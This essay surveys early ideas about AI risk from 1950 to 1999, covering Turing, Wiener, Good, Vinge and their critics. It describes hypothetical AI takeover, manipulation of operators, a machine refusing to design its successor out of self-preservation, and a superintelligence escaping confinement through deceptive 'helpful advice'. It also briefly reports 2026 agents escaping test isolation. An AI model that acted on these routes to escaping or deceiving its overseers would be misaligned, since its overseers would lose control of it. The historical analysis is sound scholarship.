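# Early Thinking About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence, 1950–1999

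## Why did Turing and Wiener think machines could escape human control?

People have worried about the risks of artificial intelligence for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. Between 1950 and 1999, a small, scattered group of mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and novelists asked what would happen if people built machines that thought better than humans. Some expected machine takeover, in which machines instead of people make the decisions that shape the world. Others feared that a machine would do exactly what its makers told it and cause harm because they had told it the wrong thing. The British mathematician Alan Turing argued for the first view in 1951, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener worked out the second in 1960.

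In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described the computers of the day as a store for numbers and instructions, a unit that carries out single operations such as multiplication, and a control that makes the operations happen in the right order. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held only about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes. These computers were interesting because they were general. With enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program, one could imitate any other machine that moves in steps from one definite state to the next, so Turing felt free to reason about computers far larger than any in existence. He also allowed that engineers might build a working machine by experiment and be unable to describe properly how it works.

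The idea of machines ruling people was already familiar from fiction. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, published an essay called "Darwin among the Machines" in 1863 and expanded it in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country destroys its machines after a scholar argues that they are evolving faster than their owners. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, but neither adopted much of his reasoning. Wiener remarked that Butler's machines supplied only power, while the new ones did some thinking and communicating.

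### Turing's machine and its teacher

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Turing (1951) described how machines could develop from calculators into something capable of taking control through a kind of schooling. An engineer could build an elaborate machine that did well on any fixed range of tests, but it would be recognizable as a machine because it would make the same sort of mistake over and over. Turing therefore proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and letting it learn.

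The machine Turing described keeps a chronological record of everything it has said, heard and played, indexed so that it can find similar situations. When it faces a choice, it looks up what it did in such situations before and whether the outcome was good or bad. If the precedents disagree, it follows the majority at first, though late in its education it might investigate and find a better rule. The teacher marks outcomes as good or bad with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine picks up further likes and dislikes by association, so that eventually a few angry words from the teacher have the same effect as the pain key. Its choices also depend partly on a tape of random digits, so its upbringing does not completely determine its behaviour.

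Turing then asked the audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. He thought that once machine thinking started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than people and go on improving, but he did not explain why they would then take control. For that to happen, either people would have to give the machines authority or the machines would have to seek it and succeed, and the lecture describes neither. His design hints at an explanation that he did not pursue. A machine that learns by association comes to treat some things as desirable even though nobody ever pressed the pleasure key for them. Experience therefore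 adds goals to those the teacher set, and the teacher may not know about them.

In *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC talk of 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) briefly considered switching the machines off. He said that even if people could keep them subservient, for instance "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species feel greatly humbled. This is an odd answer, because Turing grants that turning off the power might work and then discusses human pride instead of control.

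Turing's one forecast with numbers concerns the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In the 1950 paper he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. These computers would have a storage of about 10⁹ binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine.

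A program clearly passed Turing's test about 25 years later than he had predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants spent five minutes talking with a person and a program at the same time. When the program was GPT-4.5, instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, they took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. They were therefore right 27 per cent of the time, while Turing had predicted no more than 70 per cent. In a Finnish-language test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges did no better than guessing, with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided in 36 games. Turing also considered a harder test with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that by 1952 he thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood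 a chance at it. Five-minute conversations don't settle whether he was right, but that estimate now looks more likely to prove too cautious than too bold.

Readers still disagree about how seriously Turing meant the remark about control. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, argues that he was making fun of a press that had warned of "the monster in control", that he signalled the irony by citing a satirical novel, and that he thought the prospect remote. His tone is certainly mocking. In the BBC talk he compared the danger with the chance that the pig or the rat might supersede mankind. But his argument rests on a premise he defended in earnest for years, that machines can be taught to think. He also called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and added that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next millennium,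 and that it could reasonably cause anxiety. The most defensible reading is that Turing believed the prediction, enjoyed how much it annoyed other intellectuals and did not regard it as an emergency. Apart from the passing mention of the switch, he proposed no safeguard.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. By 1960, he could write about machines already in use. American manufacturing had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that machines produce only what people have put into them, and that people can therefore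 step in and change a machine's course whenever they like.

Wiener began with machines that surprise their makers, using checkers as his evidence. A simple game-playing program scores each legal move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces it would win and the freedom of movement it would keep, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also occasionally stops to review its past games and shifts the weights towards those that fit the games it won. Arthur Samuel had written such a program at IBM, and it could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

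A checkers program is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Samuel had supplied the list of factors, the program could not go beyond it, and it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Wiener said in a 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in *U.S. News & World Report*, that the machine had beaten its inventor systematically only until the inventor learned a little more about checkers. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, reported that by October of that year the program was beating Samuel consistently again. The case does support the narrower but useful conclusion that someone can write every line of a program and be unable to foresee its play.

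Surprises matter less if people can watch a machine and correct it, but Wiener thought people might be too slow. He granted that people can in principle come to understand any machine they build, but the understanding may arrive long after the machine has finished its task, just as a driver may react only after the car has hit a wall. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. The same problem applies to Turing's power switch, since people may be able to turn a machine off but not know when to do it until too late.

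The last premise is that people may ask for something other than what they want. Wiener took it from old stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. A machine has a misstated purpose when its goal differs from what its makers want. The better it achieves that goal, the more harm it does. If a machine works too fast for people to interfere, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

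Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt under the unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. To use invented figures, suppose the factory makes 1,000 bottles an hour around the clock, while customers buy 600. The unsold stock is the hourly surplus multiplied by the delay before someone steps in, so after 180 days it is 400 × 24 × 180, or about 1.7 million bottles. An owner who checked every week would have had about 67,000 to get rid of, which probably wouldn't have caused bankruptcy. A faster factory leaves less time to step in. At ten times the speed, with the same customers, the stock would reach 1.7 million in under eight days.

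Wiener's serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Their programmers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rule for who has won differs from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins by that rule but destroys the nation. In the 1964 interview, he warned that a computer could be made to win a war "technically" and destroy everything.

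In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener held that any system learns when it adjusts how it turns inputs into outputs to do better by some criterion of merit. In checkers the criterion is winning, and everyone agrees on what winning is. Outside games, someone has to write the criterion, and more learning does not correct a mistake in it.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* on 16 September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will, according to excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

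Samuel's description fully fits the machine in the bottle factory, but the owner still goes bankrupt. The machine has no will. Its intention, maximum production, is the one the owner specified in advance, and running the line through the night is a subsidiary intention that follows from it. Wiener's argument depends on a misstated purpose and a machine too fast to correct, so it applies even to a machine that wants nothing.

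Samuel is more convincing about a different passage. Wiener had compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave with a duller Roman master, and argued that no servant can be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. But a slave who dominates his master does so because he has wishes of his own, and the comparison is much weaker if the machine has no will. Wiener himself had written in 1952 that the danger in machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes the line as part of the basis for Wiener's "complacency" at that time, along with the belief that computers would always be severely limited.

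By 1964 Samuel had a stronger argument, which Burck reported. Samuel said machines would one day change their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. To do that, people would have to understand more than the machine did, and so they would stay in control. He admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers, but he put the chance of building one at about the chance that every American would have a coronary on the same night. The weak point in his argument is the assumption that people who set up a learning process understand what comes out of it. Samuel understood how his checkers program learned, and it still beat him. He attributed this to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which is reasonable, but speed was a large part of what worried Wiener.

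Burck argued that a company that left its judgment to a computer would soon lose out to smarter competitors, and that the warnings were a sign that people would take care. This argument may hold for bottle making, where other owners can learn from one who goes bankrupt. It is much weaker for nuclear war, which would leave no later chance to apply the lesson.

Wiener died in 1964. In the 1981 note, Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". This is a reasonable account of the computer's first three decades. No machine had started a war, and the automatic factory as Wiener imagined it hardly existed. But Wiener had warned about machines that learn, act faster than people can follow and do things nobody can undo. Few computers in 1981 did all of that, so their good record was little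 evidence about machines that would. Samuel also marveled at the growth in speed and complexity that Wiener had failed to foresee in 1952, and that growth was bringing such machines closer.

### Safe rules and careful wishes

If the problem is the purpose a machine is given, the natural remedy is to write a better one. Isaac Asimov had already done this in science fiction, introducing his three laws of robotics in 1942, as Hong notes. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. Asimov mostly used the laws as a source of plots in which they fail, though people sometimes cite them as a proposal for safe machines.

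In "Runaround" (1942), a man casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool on Mercury. Because the robot is expensive, its builders have strengthened its drive to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, this drive balances the weak order, so the robot runs in circles while the men who need the selenium face death. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they hope to hear, which does far worse damage. In the most extreme case, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy interpret the First Law as covering humanity as a whole. They decide that humanity would suffer without them and quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence. The machines can take control without breaking any of the laws because nobody had defined "harm".

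The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) follow a single rule, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They forbid any activity that might hurt somebody and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor, who wanted to prevent war, cannot stop them. People are safe but have no decisions left to make. The story illustrates a real difficulty for any rule that tells a machine to prevent harm as well as to avoid causing it, because almost everything people value carries some risk.

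Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research at MIT, drew on Williamson in a 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a novella by the mathematician Vernor Vinge. Minsky argued that anyone who lets a servant choose how to carry out a task risks accidents, and that the risk grows with the range of choices the servant has. People would be tempted to let powerful machines decide even what they should want, and a slightly careless design could then lead the machines to put their own goals ahead of ours, perhaps with the kind intention of protecting us from ourselves. Minsky went further than Wiener, who had assumed that the factory owner knew what he wanted and had only stated it badly.

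Ten years later, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn Asimov's First Law into something a program could check. Their 1994 paper, "The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", dealt with software agents that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. An agent told to free disk space can do so efficiently by deleting the user's files. To prevent such harm, Weld and Etzioni had the user write down two kinds of constraint, and did not attempt a general definition of harm. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, such as that any file without a backup continues to exist. A "restore" constraint lets the agent change something, provided that it puts it back by the end. Before acting, the agent checks the steps of its plan against these constraints and looks for another plan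 if the first violates one.

To be this precise, the method had to assume an agent that knew the state of its world completely and was the only thing changing it. It also dropped the half of Asimov's law that forbids harm through inaction, and following that half is what ruins the world in Williamson's story. (Vinge had objected a year earlier to built-in rules of any kind, because he thought competition would favour machines without them.) The constraints also protect only what somebody has thought to list. In the bottle factory, a rule against holding more than 50,000 unsold bottles would have stopped the line after 125 hours, but an owner who had thought of that rule would probably not have asked for maximum production.

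## What did Good and Vinge expect once machines could design better machines?

Samuel thought machines would design more powerful machines only after people had shown them how. Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, thought people might have to show them only once, and that machines could then improve machines themselves.

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the text of a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958. In it he imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand every problem of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving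 human beings.

Good expected little warning because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came close to some critical size. He expected the world to pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured attempts to program intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, and so would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

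He returned to the subject in a 1962 essay, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", and in conference talks that grew into his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). In it, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

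For this to happen, somebody has to build the first machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could match a person, they could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. He gave no reason for the figure, and twice the hardware need not produce a far better mind. The machine must also be willing to design a better one. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that it could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He also assumed, without saying so, that each redesign would not be too much harder than the last. Otherwise the machine might produce one better successor and then be unable to go further.

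Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", which people who quote this argument often leave out. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve the problems created by "microbes and men". Somebody had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and Good valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", although he admitted he was unsure whether the value was positive or negative. People also often omit his condition that the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is close to circular, because people need the machine's advice to control it but can rely on the advice only if the machine is already docile.

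In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, according to extracts in lukeprog's (2012) timeline of early arguments, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing had mentioned turning off the power, and Good explained why that might not work. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest that they be well paid, and choose older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, have them imprisoned or executed. The early steps would work without force if people kept taking advice that seemed sensible. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they should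 with politicians.

In 1982, as lukeprog quotes him, Good suggested that since philosophers had not solved their problems in 2,500 years, perhaps people should build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it the questions that designing an ethical machine would raise. This has the same weakness as his condition that the machine be docile, because nobody could check the answers.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote about both difficulties. In his non-fiction book *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he considered handing the regulation of a society to a machine too complex for anyone to follow, whose decisions people could judge only by their results. In his story "Golem XIV", the American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its strategy. The most advanced stop being docile but have no wish to rule anyone. They lose interest in strategy and lecture people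 on the human condition instead.

### When does the growth run away?

The explosion that Good called unquestionable depends on his unstated premise, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the first redesign takes T years and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it. If r is below 1, the total time for infinitely many redesigns is T/(1−r). With T = 2 and r = 1/2, the redesigns take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. With the same T and r = 1.1, the total has no limit. The first ten redesigns take about 32 years, including nearly five for the tenth.

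The value of r depends on how fast the designer's ability grows relative to the difficulty of the next redesign. If each redesign doubles the designer's ability but makes the next one d times as hard, then r = d/2. If the difficulty stays the same, r is 1/2. If it rises 2.2 times at each step, r is 1.1, and there is no runaway. Even then, ten doublings make the last machine 1,024 times as able as the first designer, so the world could still change enormously within a working lifetime. A value of r below 1 does not guarantee unlimited ability either, because the gains may shrink. If successive redesigns improve ability by 50 per cent, 25 per cent, 12.5 per cent and so on, it levels off at about 2.4 times its starting value, however quickly the redesigns come.

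Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, took spending into account in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). His model has two quantities, the computing power that a dollar buys, x, and the effective size of the research community, C, which counts machines as well as people. Researchers improve computers at a percentage rate proportional to their numbers, so d(ln x)/dt = A·C, where A is a constant. If the community stays the same size, computing power per dollar doubles at regular intervals. But once machines can do research, a fixed yearly budget R buys more of them each year as they get cheaper, so dC/dt = R·x. Growth in each quantity then speeds up growth in the other, and in the equations both become infinite at a finite date, even with a fixed budget.

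Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar result more briefly in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). Moravec assumed that computer speed V rises exponentially with the world's technical knowledge W, V = e^W, and that computers produce knowledge in proportion to their speed, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date at which speed becomes infinite. Speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it doubles between ten and five years before that date and again in the following two and a half years. If speed rose only in proportion to knowledge, it would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

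The infinity in both models therefore follows from an assumption about how much each bit of research helps. That assumption is based on the history of computer hardware, in which decades of work had produced regular doublings. But the same history is evidence against a simple version of the feedback. Engineers were already using better and better computers to design new ones, yet the doublings did not speed up. If the new tools made the engineers more capable, the work must have become harder at about the same rate.

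### Vinge's wall across the future

Good was mainly interested in how the explosion would start, while Vinge asked what anyone could know about the world after it. In *Omni* magazine in January 1983, Vinge compared the change to the centre of a black hole and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, according to an extract in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. He did not answer the question in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) either. Its characters, who have skipped the crucial years in suspended time, find the Earth empty and cannot tell whether humanity died out or turned into something else.

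Vinge (1993) set out the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence to arrive by one of four routes. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

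Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers believed, which would leave the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Or the philosophical arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds might be sound. In either case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would not be able to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

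Vinge thought that if superhuman machines are possible, nobody can prevent them. Advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument is persuasive for small steps, each of which brings an advantage, but less so for the final one, because Vinge also held that a superhuman machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. A government that believed him would gain nothing by building it first. His argument therefore works only if rivals expect to stay in control, or fear losing to each other more than they fear the machine.

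Cold War writers had already imagined such rivals. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union each entrust their missiles to a computer, and the two machines link up and use the missiles to make both governments obey. In the same year, a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, argued that a machine gives poor advice unless it has all the data, but effectively governs once it does. A country might still accept that risk, because a nation that refused to hand over control would be dominated by one that had. Vinge later described two states that both believe the first to reach superintelligence will win for good. In the final hours of the race, they spy on each other and take very large chances. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

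The remaining hope was to confine the machines. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on molecular machines, accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and that they were a threat. In Vinge's summary, Drexler proposed that people could surround them with rules or physical barriers and still examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement impractical even for "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that would also lead to the prisoner's release.

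At Vinge's ratio, one hour outside is about 114 years of thought inside. A guard who took a minute to read a message would give the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next. Speed has less effect on what the prisoner can learn, since a century of thinking about one sentence from a guard does not supply a second. A real machine's operators can also pause the machine while they read, which Vinge's jailers cannot do to their prisoner. And they can check some answers, such as a mathematical proof, step by step without trusting whoever wrote them. Confinement thus looks most workable when the machine does little and people check all of it, but commercial or military pressure will push towards having it do more with less checking. In 2026 AI agents got out of supposedly isolated tests, as the evaluation group METR reported that August.

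Vinge used his 1992 novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* to show how confinement might fail. Researchers revive a program from an ancient archive, confident in their precautions, and it escapes and overruns whole civilisations. Vinge thought "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind as well as in speed, would be even stranger. He argued that running a dog's mind for a thousand years would not produce human insight, so people who pictured only a faster human were probably underestimating what was coming.

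Intelligence amplification seemed to offer a gentler route, and Vinge argued that it should also be easier, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in people. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, building portable interfaces, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Good had similarly expected people and machines working closely together to achieve the best intellectual results until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge had hoped to find this route clearly safer, but admitted that he had not. He thought that amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite, and that because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

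### The replies of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. His *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collected comments from 13 people, a response from Vinge, and two weeks of open discussion by email.

Hanson himself challenged Good's missing premise. He argued that learners pick up the most valuable ideas first, so further gains get harder to find. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen a great deal over the century without accelerating. He added that a one-off improvement in thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper and gives the economy a one-off jump, not a permanently higher growth rate. This objection is strong against the view that one clever machine is enough, but weaker against Solomonoff's model, in which the number of researchers keeps rising because each improvement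 makes the next machine cheaper to buy.

The philosopher Max More helped to found the Extropians, a Californian movement for unlimited technological self-improvement. He accepted the prospect of machines with human ability but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a fast mind would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and institutions. Human scientists had not yet made themselves much smarter, and More saw no reason why human-level machines should do so at once. His argument is strongest where progress depends on factories or laboratory animals. Software research needs fewer of these, though it still needs computers to run trials.

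Several commentators disputed the claim that the future beyond the Singularity was unknowable. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted that superhuman machines would still be limited by the laws of physics and by proofs that no computer can efficiently solve certain problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, so people could predict a good deal by asking who would build it and what they valued. He thought a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible was implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build one. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only through a serious mistake. A misstated purpose, like the one that bankrupts Wiener's factory owner, is such a mistake.

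Vinge said he had never meant that anything became infinite, and reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past advances. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would be far safer. By the end of the discussion, Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his more dramatic views on timing.

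The most useful part of the reply is Vinge's account of how he could be wrong. He proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would add only a fixed amount to what software can do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity. He had already explored a version of this in his fiction, where superhuman minds are impossible in some regions of the galaxy, the "Slow Zone", and technology stalls there after a few centuries. He suggested judging which outcome was more likely by watching how people made their most powerful systems. He would bet on the stall if they kept engineering software deterministically, but thought the Singularity more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods.

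### The forecasts in December 2026

Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, and it did not. He was better at describing the machine than at dating it. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned through positive and negative reinforcement and handled ordinary language with great facility, which is a fair outline of today's leading systems. (He also thought that its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters.)

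Vinge's predicted window runs to the end of 2030. Developers now train their most capable systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and often cannot predict what the result will do, which is the sign Vinge proposed in 1998. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so part of the loop that Good described is already running. That alone does not show that r is below 1, because the work can get harder as machines do more of it, as happened for decades with computer-aided chip design. Better evidence would be comparable advances arriving at ever shorter intervals without a matching rise in spending on people and computers.

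## Why did critics doubt superhuman machines or fear computers for other reasons?

Good's forecast of when the ultraintelligent machine would arrive was one of many that failed. Several others came from the founders of artificial intelligence research. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth workshop. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it, and they expected ten researchers to make a significant advance in one summer.

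Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in a talk in November 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of programs. He and Newell published the talk the next year, and in 1964 Burck found that Simon still stood by all four predictions. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky later said he had been misquoted, so the quotation is poor evidence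 of what he believed.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such claims with results and found early successes followed by sudden difficulties. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with little success. One leading scientist had claimed that a geometry program found a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300.

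The British government's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess artificial intelligence research. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which possibilities multiply at each step of a search. If every chess position allows 30 moves, for example, looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two.

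Britain cut its funding, and the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began to insist on military uses. This 1970s slump was the first "AI winter". Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed outside their narrow subjects. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and a second winter lasted into the 1990s. The forecasters had underestimated the work, but the winters did not prove it impossible. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk.

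### Three arguments against machine minds

Dreyfus thought the difficulties had a common source. Digital computers process separate, unambiguous pieces of data by explicit rules, and he argued that much human skill does not fit that form. A person betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past performance, but the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. No list of such facts is ever complete, so a machine could never finish checking them all, and if it ignored some it would occasionally miss the one that mattered. People keep these possibilities at the edge of awareness and notice them when they matter. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus added that this ability comes from having a body and learning to cope with the world through it. He considered natural language totally intractable for digital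 computers and thought they could make only slight progress in chess, go and difficult mathematics.

Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, replied angrily in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He objected that Dreyfus treated the problems of particular programs as obstacles for all programs. He argued that people at the races miss decisive facts too, so Dreyfus was asking machines to be better than humans. He also said Dreyfus had never considered whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where early ones had failed. Papert had arranged for Dreyfus to play a new MIT chess program, which beat him.

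Papert was right about what digital computers could do. They now beat the best players at chess and go and converse in ordinary language. But Dreyfus was largely right that nobody could produce these skills by writing down rules. Today's language systems learn from examples by adjusting a huge number of weights. The computer still follows explicit rules when it adds and multiplies, but the skill is in the weights, and no programmer has to be able to state it. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine with explicit operations must also have explicit knowledge. His horse-racing example is still a useful warning, because a machine that leaves out the decisive fact can do great harm if people rely on it.

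In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding, even if the machine performs perfectly. He imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running a program also just manipulates symbols.

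The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can say that his head would then contain a second mind that does understand it. Because the thought experiment assumes perfect answers, no improvement in a machine's answers can settle the dispute. For the same reason, the argument doesn't bear on whether machines are dangerous. If the characters leaving the room are launch orders to a missile base, the base will launch its missiles whether or not anyone in the room understands the orders. Vinge was therefore wrong to list Searle's argument among those that might rule out superhuman machines, because at most it shows that such machines wouldn't understand anything.

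The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that there is a limit to what computers can do. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of formal rules that a computer could apply, that covers basic arithmetic and that never leads to a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that such a set of rules cannot prove. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so their understanding cannot be the product of any such rules. He suspected that it depends on undiscovered physics in the brain.

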